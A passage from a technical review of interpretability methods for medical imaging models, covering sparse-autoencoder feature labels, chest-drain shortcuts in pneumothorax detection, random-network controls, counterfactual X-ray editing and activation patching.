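Labelling a whole dictionary also takes a lot of computation. The MAIRA-2 team's procedure used 250 examples for each of 16,299 features, or about 4.1 million examples in total. GPT-4o received each feature's 50 naming examples together, but its scoring was better with one example at a time, so scoring alone took up to 3.3 million requests. Including one X-ray with each example would add another billion tokens for the explainer to process, at the 256 tokens MedGemma uses per image.

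Radiologists can't do this work at the same scale. At ten seconds per example, 4.1 million readings would take one person about 11,300 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

### Substitutes for a trusted explainer

Researchers who study general image-text models sometimes name a feature without an explainer model, by choosing the word from a fixed list whose vector is closest to the feature's direction. Renzulli and colleagues considered this for MedCLIP but decided that a robust medical vocabulary would be too hard to build.

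Structured finding labels are more practical for common diseases. A classifier or a radiologist labels each image once, and simple arithmetic then shows which features match which labels. Labelling all 158,555 cases in the MAIRA-2 team's training set would take 4% as many readings as the team's 4.1 million. But the 14 standard categories can't describe a feature for a tube's position. Most of the labels also come from reports, so they miss whatever the reports omit. Labels based on CT avoid this problem, but they exist only for patients who had both a CT and an X-ray.

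Annotated regions are useful for checking features that depend on position. Lotfinia and colleagues used 452 cases in which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. If a patch-level feature labelled "consolidation" is active mainly inside such boxes, this supports the label without an explainer. The boxes can also be used to test how reliable an explainer is. When the team blacked out the marked region, the three multimodal models that used the image changed only 17.5–33.5% of their correct answers. This could be partly because some findings have visible signs outside the box, but a model that usually gives the same answer without the marked region is unreliable for identifying what a feature responds to.

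A panel of explainers can reduce errors if its members make different ones. If their errors are independent, three judges with the sensitivity and specificity from the example, deciding by majority, would have a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.90, and the perfect feature would score 0.83. If all three make the same errors, the score stays at 0.74 and labelling takes three times as many model calls. The atelectasis result suggests that for some findings, current open models on a panel would mostly make the same errors.

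Radiologists could still check a sample. At ten seconds each, 50 images for each of 100 features would take about 14 hours. Even then, we shouldn't expect perfect scores, since the radiologists in Lotfinia and colleagues' study agreed with the dataset's labels only 82–86% of the time, and some of those labels are probably wrong. Renzulli and colleagues call for experts to validate the names themselves. But if only a few hours are available, it may be better to have radiologists label images for the most common findings and measure the automatic judge's sensitivity and specificity on them. These measurements could then be used to correct the scores of all features for those findings, including features no radiologist has looked at.

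## How can one tell that a feature means what its label says?

Findings, devices and treatments tend to occur together in medical images. For example, doctors often treat a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A feature that is active on most X-rays with a pneumothorax may therefore represent the drain, and even an explainer model that reads X-rays perfectly could mislabel it.

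### A wrong label with a good score

Suppose we have 1,000 X-rays:

| | Chest drain | No chest drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 60 | 40 |
| No pneumothorax | 20 | 880 |

If a feature is active on every image with a drain and on no others, it is active on 80 images, 60 of which show a pneumothorax. As a test for pneumothorax, it has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.6. But it is inactive on all 40 pneumothorax cases without a drain, which are the ones a doctor most needs to know about.

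If this feature is labelled "pneumothorax", the detection score won't show that the label is wrong. Suppose the judge recognises every pneumothorax and sees 100 active and 100 inactive examples, drawn in the table's proportions. It answers "yes" for 75 of the active examples and about 4 of the inactive ones, because 40 of the 920 inactive images show a pneumothorax. The F1 is 0.84 and the accuracy is 85%, so the wrong label passes both the 0.75 mark from the MAIRA-2 study and the 70% cutoff from MedSAE.

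Splitting the images by whether they show a drain shows that the feature tracks drains. It is active in all 80 images with a drain and in none of the other 920, so within either group, whether it is active does not help distinguish images with pneumothorax from those without.

### How much classifiers rely on drains

*Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (2018) noted that a network trained to detect pneumothorax had also learned to detect chest drains. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on a standard classifier for NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the classifier's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. In the test set, 80% of pneumothoraces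 had a drain.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with classifiers trained on CheXpert. The table gives their results for the largest training set, 24,000 images.

| Study | Test images | AUC, pneumothorax with drain | AUC, pneumothorax without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH-CXR14 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
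| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | NIH-CXR14 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report a precision of 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without, but this comparison exaggerates the problem. Cases with drains were four times as common, so if both precisions were calculated using the same false alarms, a classifier that found both kinds of case equally well would still have a precision of 0.90 with drains and about 0.69 without.

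The AUC gap could also arise because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is easier to see. In the tests by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, none of the images without a pneumothorax had a drain, so we can't tell how often a drain alone would have caused a false positive.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a classifier on a CheXpert set built so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the others had none. The classifier had an AUC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease were both present or both absent. On images with only one of the two, the AUC was 0.226, so the classifier ranked a healthy lung with a drain above an undrained pneumothorax in about 77% of pairs. A difference in size can't explain a result so far below chance.

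The experiment probably overstates the effect in ordinary data, because the researchers kept only images that a drain detector scored as very likely or very unlikely to contain a drain. The test set also had only 100 images. But pretrained medical encoders showed the same pattern when the researchers froze them and trained only a small classifier on top. The AUC fell from 0.893 to 0.568 with MedSigLIP, an encoder from the MedGemma project, and from 0.898 to 0.642 with Microsoft's MedImageInsight.

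Adjusting the original classifier's scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups, raised the AUC from 0.226 to 0.73 without retraining the network. The scores must therefore have contained some information about the disease itself. So an encoder can contain both a feature for pneumothorax itself and one for drains, and finding the pneumothorax feature doesn't show that the classifier relies on it.

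Models don't have to rely on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* excluded images with drains and still reported AUCs above 0.94.

Medical dictionaries probably contain features with the same ambiguity. Of the 21 names that Renzulli and colleagues obtained for MedSAE, four combine a disease with a device. One describes a severe right-sided pneumothorax with "multiple lines/tubes in place", and another a cardiac device with pulmonary edema. Such a feature could represent the disease, the device, or intensive-care patients in general. The team's control with shuffled names can't distinguish between these possibilities, because even for a feature that represents drains, the label "pneumothorax" would beat a randomly assigned name.

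None of the SAE studies described so far appears to have split its results by device, though the labels needed to do so are no longer hard to get. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that took 30 minutes to train on one graphics card. It found every drain in its test set and had an overall accuracy of 97.1%.

### Would a random network give the same features?

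Researchers who study general-purpose models have worried that a feature can have a convincing label even if the model never learned the concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They labelled 100 features per SAE and tested whether a judge could use each label to identify the words that activated the feature. In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, though the gap was clearer in the smallest models.

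A random network can score well because its input is already structured. The word "clips" enters the network as the same vector each time, and random layers preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find a feature that is active on the word. The label is then accurate, but the feature reflects the vocabulary rather than anything the model computed.

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the two kinds of model. If p_t is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

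H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature that is active only on the word "clips" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one spread evenly over four words has an entropy of 2 bits. This entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but stayed low in models with random weights. Measuring it would take little work for the MAIRA-2 dictionary, whose best features include one for surgical clips and one for the word "however". Comparing the dictionary with one from a random-weight copy of MAIRA-2 would be a stronger check. The published study includes neither check.

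Wesp and colleagues used a random encoder as a control for their CT and MRI features, and it was much worse at identifying anatomy. But they left it out of the naming test because, they said, it had no semantic structure. Heap's random models did surprisingly well on that kind of test, so we don't know how many of the random encoder's features would have received a convincing description.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The label score, measured as accuracy, was 0.87 for the restricted dictionaries and 0.90 for normal ones. In a test of targeted edits to facts, such as changing the country a city belongs to, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.73 and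 the normal ones 0.72.

These restricted dictionaries are only partly random, because training could still move their directions. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Freezing the directions completely lowered the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Training therefore matters, but the label score is a poor measure of how much.

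Their synthetic experiment is more worrying for medicine. They generated vectors from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three of them, including the Matryoshka and BatchTopK designs that the MAIRA-2 team combined, recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. If this carries over to real activations, a radiology dictionary with good reconstruction would represent normal hearts and routine tubes well but miss many rare diseases. The synthetic features occurred independently, unlike clinical findings, and the researchers expect more realistic data to make recovery harder.

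No medical study described here has used a random dictionary as a control.

### A second training run and a linear probe

Another control is to train the SAE again from a different random start and see which features return. For each direction dᵢ in one dictionary, the researcher finds the most similar direction d′ⱼ in the other:

match(i) = maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d′ⱼ)

A feature that has no close match when the SAE is retrained may be an accident of training. Korznikov and colleagues cite, as a known problem of SAEs, a 2025 result by Paulo and Belrose that dictionaries trained on the same data learn different features. In medicine, Zafeiriou and colleagues came closest to testing for this when they retrained their pathology SAE three times, but they compared the tissue maps and not the individual features. Stable maps probably matter more to a clinical user. Retraining would not expose the drain feature,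 though, because the drains are really in the images and most runs should find them.

Comparing an SAE with a linear probe tests whether the SAE adds anything. If a probe on the original activations detects a finding better than any SAE feature does, researchers who already have labels may not need the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 results from Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and from Wu and colleagues, as evidence that SAEs underperform on practical tasks. Google still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year, and both random-control studies present their findings as criticism of the metrics, without rejecting SAEs altogether.

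Wesp and colleagues found a similar result in medical tests. Replacing the original vectors with SAE features lowered the AUC for identifying anatomy from 0.907 to about 0.82 for BiomedParse and from 0.912 to about 0.85 for DINOv3, even with the best SAE settings. A dictionary's advantage over a probe is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

Choosing the best feature for a finding also requires fresh test images. With m unrelated features and n images, the highest correlation that arises by chance is roughly

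√(2 ln m / n)

If none of 16,384 features were related to a disease, the largest correlation between any of them and the disease label across 200 images would still be about 0.3 by chance. A feature with that correlation could look like a weak detector of a rare disease until someone tests it on other patients.

Probes don't protect against shortcuts either. The small classifiers that Kina and Petersen trained on frozen encoders were essentially probes, and they learned to use the drains.

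### Features that split, absorb or overlap

Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. It produces the opposite error from the drain feature. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for pneumothorax with a drain, and the general pneumothorax feature stops being active on those images. In the example, the general feature would then be active only on the 40 cases without a drain, so its recall would be 0.4.

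The detection score barely changes. Every active example shows a pneumothorax, but only about 6 of 100 inactive ones do (60 of 960), so a perfect judge would get an F1 of 0.97. Measuring how many cases of the disease the feature finds requires disease labels on a representative set of images, because the recall in a detection score does not measure this.

The Matryoshka design reduces absorption in general models, but the medical studies that use it don't appear to have measured whether it does so for clinical findings. Bouzid and colleagues did count features with repeated labels, which is a rough check for splitting.

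Overlapping directions can also make a feature active when the finding it is labelled with is absent. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that ordinary SAEs work best when the feature directions are nearly at right angles, because the encoder calculates all strengths in one step. Suppose the directions for pneumothorax and drain have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which is plausible if the two mostly appeared together in the training images. If an image has a pneumothorax of strength 2 and no drain, a simple encoder that compares the activation with each direction gives strengths of 2 for pneumothorax and 1.2 for drain. A threshold above 1.2 would remove this error but also miss faint drains.

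Costa's alternative, based on an older method called matching pursuit, selects one feature at a time. It picks the direction that fits best, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. In the example, it selects pneumothorax at strength 2, which leaves nothing to assign to the drain feature. If both are present at strength 1, however, it wrongly assigns 1.6 to whichever it selects first and 0.64 to the other. The published comparison is mainly on handwritten digits, where this design reconstructed the images better than four ordinary designs. How well it separates clinical findings is still unknown.

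### Checking a label against an outside standard

Researchers can often check a feature label such as "sarcasm" or "legal language" only against another language model's output. Medicine offers better checks because some image collections, such as the SIIM-ACR images that Kina and Petersen used, include experts' outlines of the disease and separate labels for drains. If a patch-level feature labelled "pneumothorax" is active mostly along the drain and not where the lung has collapsed, the label is wrong.

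One could use a medical ontology, which arranges terms from general to specific, to look for splitting and absorption. A feature for pleural effusion should activate on small, large, left and right effusions, with similar recall for each. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did the equivalent for a hip fracture classifier, which found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

Repeat scans provide another test. If a doctor inserts a drain and the lung expands again, the second X-ray shows a smaller pneumothorax and a new drain, so a pneumothorax feature should become weaker and a drain feature stronger. Other things also change between scans, which is why researchers would like to edit a single finding in an image instead. But repeat scans are real images, and MIMIC-CXR contains many of them. None of the SAE studies described here reports this test.

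The external labels used to check a feature can also contain errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that in MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the original labels marked only 60% of cases with degenerative joint disease as abnormal. A feature that accurately detected the disease would look inaccurate when judged by those labels.

The comparison with the standard also has to be strict enough. Wesp and colleagues counted a feature as coherent if its top ten slices had more organs in common than the average for random sets of slices. 3,682 of the BiomedParse features and 3,577 of the DINOv3 features passed this test, but roughly half of all random sets would pass it too. A threshold that only 5% of random sets exceed would be more informative.

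### Features for race, sex and hospital

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from medical images, as Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022, so an encoder may well have features for it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures of medical imaging systems often concentrate in demographic or technical subgroups, and that developers may lack the data needed to identify those groups. A dictionary could help by suggesting subgroups nobody had recorded. Renzulli and colleagues cite a study that used SAEs this way to find dataset biases in a melanoma detector.

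As of October 2026, no published study appears to have systematically searched for race or sex features in a medical VLM. The closest work is probably Witte and colleagues' study of features for how a pathology slide was prepared and scanned. Wesp and colleagues report that some of their feature descriptions mention demographics, but the model that wrote the descriptions also received the patients' metadata. If the images that most strongly activated a feature happened to come from elderly patients, the description could mention age even though the feature responds to something else.

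A demographic feature needs the same split as the drain feature, because age, sex and disease are also related. Such a feature isn't necessarily evidence of bias, since breast tissue changes how a chest X-ray looks and an encoder may need to account for it. Performance differences alone are weak evidence of which features are responsible. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found higher AUCs for women, while two earlier studies with different test designs had found lower performance for them.

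Features that track which hospital a scan came from can only be detected in data from several hospitals, which rules out the MAIRA-2 dictionary. Wesp and colleagues used scans from ten institutions, so their dictionaries are a better place to start.

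## Can a medical image be changed in one finding and nothing else?

Sorting real X-rays by whether they show a chest drain can reveal that a feature tracks drains, but not whether the pneumothorax or the drain makes a model write "pneumothorax" in its report. Testing that requires two images that differ only in the pneumothorax. When Bouzid and colleagues studied MAIRA-2 in 2025, few models could make such a pair. A new X-ray editor makes only the requested change in about 93% of cases, its developers reported in October 2026. Older editors did worse in the same test, and images from any of them, old or new, need checking before they can support a causal conclusion.

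### How general-purpose work makes its pairs

To measure the effect of activation patching, researchers compare the score ℓ of the correct answer for the changed image with and without activations copied from the original image:

effect = ℓ(changed image, patched) − ℓ(changed image)

The patch restores every difference that the copied activations contain. If the changed image lacks both the pneumothorax and the drain, patching a layer that represents only the drain can have a large effect, and that layer can be mistaken for the place where the model detects pneumothorax.

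Early studies of vision-language models covered the whole image in random noise or masked random parts of it. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) argue in *V-SEAM* that these methods can't isolate a single property, such as an object's colour. Strong noise also gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data, so the results can be misleading.

V-SEAM edits one element of an image at a time. GPT-4o, guided by ten handwritten examples, changes one element of a question, such as "red" to "green". A bounding box locates the object, the segmentation model SAM outlines it, and the image editor PowerPaint redraws only that region. The team inspected the results and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had changed something else. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly for the original image and incorrectly for the edited one. They used these pairs to find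 that two general models process objects mostly in earlier layers than attributes and relations.

The method assumes that the object has an outline, that the rest of the scene can stay the same when the object changes, and that an ordinary person can see whether the edit worked. All three assumptions are reasonable for a red car in a photograph.

In 2024, Shaham and colleagues presented an agent that interprets neurons by generating images to test hypotheses about what they respond to. Bouzid and colleagues suggest using this kind of pipeline to find more interpretable features in MAIRA-2. But the test only works if the image generator can draw a concept without the things that usually accompany it.

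### Why X-rays are harder

A disease often affects several structures. An effusion, for example, also affects the lung behind it. An enlarged heart changes the visible outline of the lungs, so removing the enlargement from an image means redrawing the lungs too.

What an edit should leave unchanged depends on its purpose. A patient who had never had a pneumothorax would probably have no drain either, so a realistic alternative history would remove both. But to test what a model relies on, we want the less realistic image in which only the pneumothorax is gone. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (Afaq and Raza, 2026) uses "counterfactual" in this visual sense and makes no claim about what would have happened to the patient.

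Image generators tend to make the realistic version because they learn from the same hospital data as the models under study. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) tested two general-purpose editing methods on X-rays with a pneumothorax and a drain. LANCE, which uses only a text prompt, could remove the drain along with the pneumothorax. DiffEdit first predicts which region to edit, but that region often included the drain and missed parts of the pneumothorax. The predicted region's overlap with the true outline of the pneumothorax averaged 18.4 out of 100.

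Guiding the generator with a disease classifier can cause the opposite error. In one example from *PRISM* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025), such a method left an effusion almost unchanged, but the classifier still classified the edited image as healthy because it had learned to associate effusions with medical devices.

V-SEAM's manual check is also much more expensive for X-rays, since most people can't tell whether a faint pneumothorax is gone.

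### From new patients to local edits

RoentGen, one of the best-known chest X-ray generators, creates an image from the text of a report rather than from an existing X-ray, so changing one phrase can produce an image of a different patient. Min, You and colleagues (2026) measured this in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*, which compares RoentGen with three editors, including their own, InstructX2X. They asked each system to produce a patient's later X-ray. RoentGen received the later report, while the editors received the earlier X-ray and a description of what had changed.

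| Image source | Findings match the later report (AUC) | Race preserved (AUC) | Age preserved (correlation) | Distance from real images (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real later X-ray | 84.7 | 99.6 | 88.8 | – |
| RoentGen | 84.5 | 53.2 | 18.6 | 35.2 |
| RadEdit | 82.8 | 80.3 | 48.2 | 26.3 |
| BiomedJourney | 81.3 | 79.1 | 64.4 | 12.5 |
| InstructX2X without a mask | 83.5 | 96.2 | 82.0 | 1.9 |
| InstructX2X | 83.3 | 97.7 | 82.8 | 2.6 |

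(All values except FID are multiplied by 100. FID compares the statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better.)

RoentGen's images match the findings almost as well as real X-rays do, but its score for preserving the patient's race is close to chance. Using its output in a causal test is therefore little better than using a different patient's scan.

InstructX2X learned from pairs of scans of the same patient, which the team had aligned by rotating, scaling and shifting them. To decide where to edit, it predicts the noise in a partly noised image twice, with and without the instruction, and compares the predictions:

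R = normalised |ε(image, instruction) − ε(image, no instruction)|

G = M ⊙ R

The method edits only where G exceeds a threshold. M is a mask of the places where radiologists marked the finding in other X-rays. The mask is the same for every patient, so it doesn't prevent edits to a drain that lies inside it. For findings other than the eight annotated ones, M covers the whole image.

The table shows that the mask does little to help preserve race and age, and that most of the improvement over the other systems occurs without it. But Min and colleagues did not include the obvious control, an unedited copy of the earlier X-ray. A copy would preserve race and age almost perfectly, and it might also score fairly well on findings, because many of them persist from one scan to the next. Race and age are also crude measures of identity, since an edit can preserve both and still remove a pacemaker.

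A stricter test could be whether a network still recognises the patient after the edit. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) measures how well edited retinal images preserve identity, and cites work by Packhäuser and colleagues on re-identifying patients from chest X-rays.

### Telling the editor what to keep

RadEdit deals with the drain directly by using two masks. The edit mask E marks the pneumothorax and the keep mask K marks the drain. The method first adds noise to the X-ray in steps and records what it needs to reverse them. It then removes the noise again, guided by the prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process". At each step it combines a noise prediction made with the prompt, ε_p, and one made without it, ε_u:

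noise = ε_u + 15 · E ⊙ (ε_p − ε_u)

next image = K ⊙ original + (1 − K) ⊙ denoised

Here "original" means the source X-ray with the noise level for that step. The prompt affects only the area inside E, and the drain is restored at every step. The area outside both masks can adapt slightly, which avoids visible seams. But where the masks overlap, restoring the drain also restores the pneumothorax around it.

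Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit to remove the pneumothorax from X-rays that also showed a drain, which gave them 628 images with a drain but no pneumothorax. The real test set had only 16 such images. A classifier trained on data in which the two nearly always occurred together was 93.3% accurate on real images but 17.9% accurate on the edited ones. To check whether bad edits caused the drop, they also tested a classifier that had learned to outline both pneumothoraces and drains. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, so most of the edits must have removed the pneumothorax convincingly. The remaining 12-point drop could come from flawed edits or from some continued reliance on drains.

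A network that outlines the lungs can help check whether an edit changed the anatomy. On real X-rays, its outlines had an overlap of 95.5 with the correct ones. After RadEdit added edema (fluid in the lungs), the overlap with the original outlines was 93.9, compared with 78.9 after LANCE did. This test is useful because a shifted lung border would be hard to notice in an average over all pixels.

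They also discarded edits for which the change in the image's vector didn't point in a similar direction to the change in the text's vector:

score = cos(ΔI, ΔT)

Both vectors come from an encoder trained on X-rays and reports. If that encoder associates drains with pneumothorax, an edit that wrongly removes both could score well. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may be biased and that no generative editor can guarantee it will make no unwanted changes.

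PRISM needs no masks. Kumar and colleagues turned CheXpert's labels into short captions and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, on them. Changing the caption can then remove a disease or a device. They measured how well identity was preserved by the average difference in pixel values, which was 0.031 for PRISM and 0.091 for an older method. This average can miss changes to small objects. If a drain covering 0.5% of the image and differing from its background by 0.3 disappeared, it would add only 0.0015 to the average. They measured device removal by the change in a classifier's prediction (0.845 versus 0.781), but they used a different classifier for each method, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

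Newer methods mostly try to confine the edit. In *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) restrict the generator's attention with organ masks, because edits otherwise distort anatomy elsewhere in the image. They also point out that subtle lesions give the generator only a weak signal.

### A test of all the conditions together

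Afaq and Raza's editor runs two versions of the denoising process, one that follows the instruction and one that doesn't, and a learned gate mixes them at every step. At the end, it copies the original pixels back everywhere outside a mask A:

result = (1 − A) ⊙ original + A ⊙ proposal

They tested it on 2,400 requests to add or remove one of six findings in MIMIC-CXR images. An edit counted as valid only if it made the requested change, changed nothing else, and produced an image with no structural faults or artefacts. They also ran three older editors on the same requests.

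| Editor | Valid edits | Requested change made | Something else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 78.3% | 93.2% | 9.0% |
| InstructX2X | 79.1% | 92.8% | 8.0% |
| RadEdit | 82.7% | 92.0% | 7.0% |
| Afaq and Raza, without the gate | 91.8% | 96.3% | 1.4% |
| Afaq and Raza, full editor | 93.5% | 97.4% | 0.8% |

All of the editors usually make the requested change, but they differ more in what else they alter. The gate adds only 1.7 percentage points, so most of the advantage over the older editors comes from the rest of the system, including copying original pixels. The share of valid edits also varied by finding, from 98.1% for adding an effusion to 87.5% for removing atelectasis. When the original image contained a device, the edit preserved it in 476 of 480 requests.

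Two readers who didn't know which editor had made each image reviewed 240 requests per method. Their figures, 93.3% for the full editor and 82.1% for RadEdit, were similar to those from the automatic evaluation, which makes a serious error in that evaluation less likely. But the developers ran both their own system and the competing ones, using images from the hospital their system was trained on. RadEdit also depends heavily on the quality of its masks. The comparison leaves out newer editors such as RadCF and MedXEdit-GRPO.

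### Drawing what a feature changes

In their work on SAE-Rad, Abdulaal and colleagues used image generation for a different purpose, to see what a feature of the image encoder represents. They trained a diffusion model to generate a chest X-ray from the encoder's class token, then changed one feature and generated the image again.

The procedure sets the feature's strength fᵢ to a new value β, decodes the features back into a class token, and adds the part of the original token that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, this amounts to moving the original token h along the feature's direction dᵢ:

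h_new = h + (β − fᵢ) dᵢ

The paper gives the correction for the reconstruction error with the opposite sign, which is probably a typo because it would double the error. The team set β to 15 to add the concept and to 0 to remove it. They show results for two features. One makes a pacemaker appear and disappear, and the other changes the size of the heart.

These pictures help check a feature's label. If a feature labelled "pneumothorax" made a chest drain appear, we would doubt the label. But the drain might come from the diffusion model instead, because that model was also trained on MIMIC-CXR, where pneumothorax and drains usually occur together. The reversal is a weak test, because adding a vector and subtracting it again restores the token whatever the feature means.

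The images are too coarse for many causal tests. They measure 128 by 128 pixels, or roughly 3 millimetres of chest per pixel, so the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung could vanish. The class token also only summarises the X-ray, so the generator may not reproduce details that the token omits.

### Pairs that need no generator

Researchers can avoid generated images altogether, but each alternative changes something besides the finding or doesn't change the finding at all.

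| Changed input | What stays the same | What else could explain a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Region masked out | Question, patient, rest of the image | The mask itself, or a device or second finding underneath it |
| Blank image | Question | Loss of all image information, and an unfamiliar input |
| Another patient's X-ray | Question, general type of image | Anatomy, age, devices, other diseases, positioning |
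| Sentence that contradicts the image | Image | Trust in text over images, or an unusual prompt |
| Paraphrased question | Image, intended meaning | Length, grammar, or an accidental change of meaning |
| Earlier scan of the same patient | Patient, much of the anatomy | Treatment, breathing, positioning, exposure, other changes |

Masking is especially problematic in X-rays because no shade is neutral. Air appears dark, so a black rectangle over the lung could resemble a pneumothorax, while a light one could resemble consolidation. A second mask of the same size and shade over a healthy region helps separate the effect of the mask from the effect of removing the finding.

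Replacing the image with a blank one tests whether the model uses the picture at all. If patching in activations from the original run then restores the answer, those activations may be restoring any information from the image, such as the patient's sex or the position of the heart.

With other patients' X-rays, averaging over many pairs removes only differences that are unrelated to the finding. Let F be the effect of a pneumothorax on the model's score and D the effect of a drain. If the two effects simply add up, the average difference between patients with and without a pneumothorax is

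F + D (p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the two groups that have a drain. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, these were 60 of 100 and 20 of 900, so 58% of the drain's effect would remain however many pairs we averaged. Pairing patients who both have a drain, or both have none, removes it, but researchers have to know which devices and diseases to match.

Contradicting sentences and paraphrases change the text but not the image, so neither can isolate how the model recognises a pneumothorax. A contradicting sentence can show whether the decoder follows the text or the image, and a paraphrase shows how sensitive it is to wording, as in the MedGemma study. For patching, it also helps if both versions of the text have the same number of tokens, because inserting "no" before "pneumothorax" shifts every later token by one position.

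Two scans of one patient are probably the best substitute for an edited image, since both are real. But Afaq and Raza warn that even if the second report mentions no new finding, the images may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Some pairs also have more than one recorded change, and the pairs behind InstructX2X average 1.33. The two scans may also be misaligned, which is a problem for patching that edited images don't have. Each of MAIRA-2's image patches covers about a centimetre of the chest, so if the patient stands a centimetre further to the left in the second scan, the same token shows a different piece of anatomy.

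### Checking an edited image before using it

The tests above suggest a procedure for a study that removes a pneumothorax and asks which parts of a model respond.

1. Before editing, list what has to stay the same, such as drains, other findings and the outlines of the heart and lungs. Mark the protected area without using the editor's own mask. Otherwise, as Afaq and Raza point out, an editor that copies the original pixels outside its mask gets a perfect score by construction.

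2. Check that the pneumothorax is gone with a classifier that played no part in training or guiding the editor. First test this classifier on real X-rays that have a drain without a pneumothorax, and the reverse.

3. Check each protected item separately, with a drain detector, classifiers for the other findings and a network that outlines the lungs. Look at the largest local differences as well as the average.

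4. Make a sham edit by running the original through the same editor with the same mask but no requested change. It will contain similar traces of processing and still show the pneumothorax. Compare the model's score for the edited image with its score for the sham. If the sham and the untouched original already get different answers, the model is reacting to the editing.

5. Ask radiologists to review a random sample, mixed with real X-rays and sham edits. If they find no failures in 100 edits, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

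6. Analyse every pair that passes these checks, including those for which the model's answer stays the same. V-SEAM's rule of keeping only changed answers can concentrate bad edits. Suppose that 7% of edits also remove the drain, and that the answer changes for 80% of these but only 30% of the clean ones. Bad edits would then make up 17% of the pairs that the rule keeps.

7. Repeat the experiment by adding a pneumothorax to X-rays without one, and with a second editor or repeat scans of the same patients. If a layer seems important only with one editor's images, a flaw in that editor is a more likely explanation than a mechanism for recognising pneumothorax.

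## Does activation patching locate the causes of wrong clinical answers?

Once researchers have two inputs that differ in one respect, they can begin activation patching. For a yes/no question, they usually track the decision margin Δ, as in the MedGemma study. The effect of a patch is the share of the gap between the two runs that it closes:

R = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

The source run supplies the activation and the target run receives it. Suppose Δ is 3 for an X-ray with a pneumothorax and −3 after an editor removes the pneumothorax. If copying one layer's activation from the source run (the original X-ray) into the target run (the edited one) raises Δ from −3 to 1.5, R is 0.75 and the answer changes to "yes".

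Patching tests whether an activation is enough to change the answer, while ablation tests whether the model needs a component. *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) used both to look for the attention heads responsible for two kinds of wrong answer in medical VLMs. It found small sets of heads whose removal makes both errors less common. But it is less clear what these heads do, and studies of general-purpose models show that the result of a patch depends heavily on where researchers apply it.

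### Where to apply the patch

In text-only models, researchers corrupt words to create the second input. If the answer depends on an image, they have to corrupt the visual tokens. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added random noise with three times the visual tokens' normal standard deviation, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time. This method doesn't require edited images but, like the noise used in earlier studies, it can't isolate a single property of the image.

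The position of the patch matters too. Studies of text-only models often patch only the last token, where the model produces its answer. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested this on nine general VLMs, using pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. They copied activations from a run with a yellow banana and counted how often the answer changed from blue to yellow:

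| Positions replaced | Answers that changed to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last token only | 0–1% |

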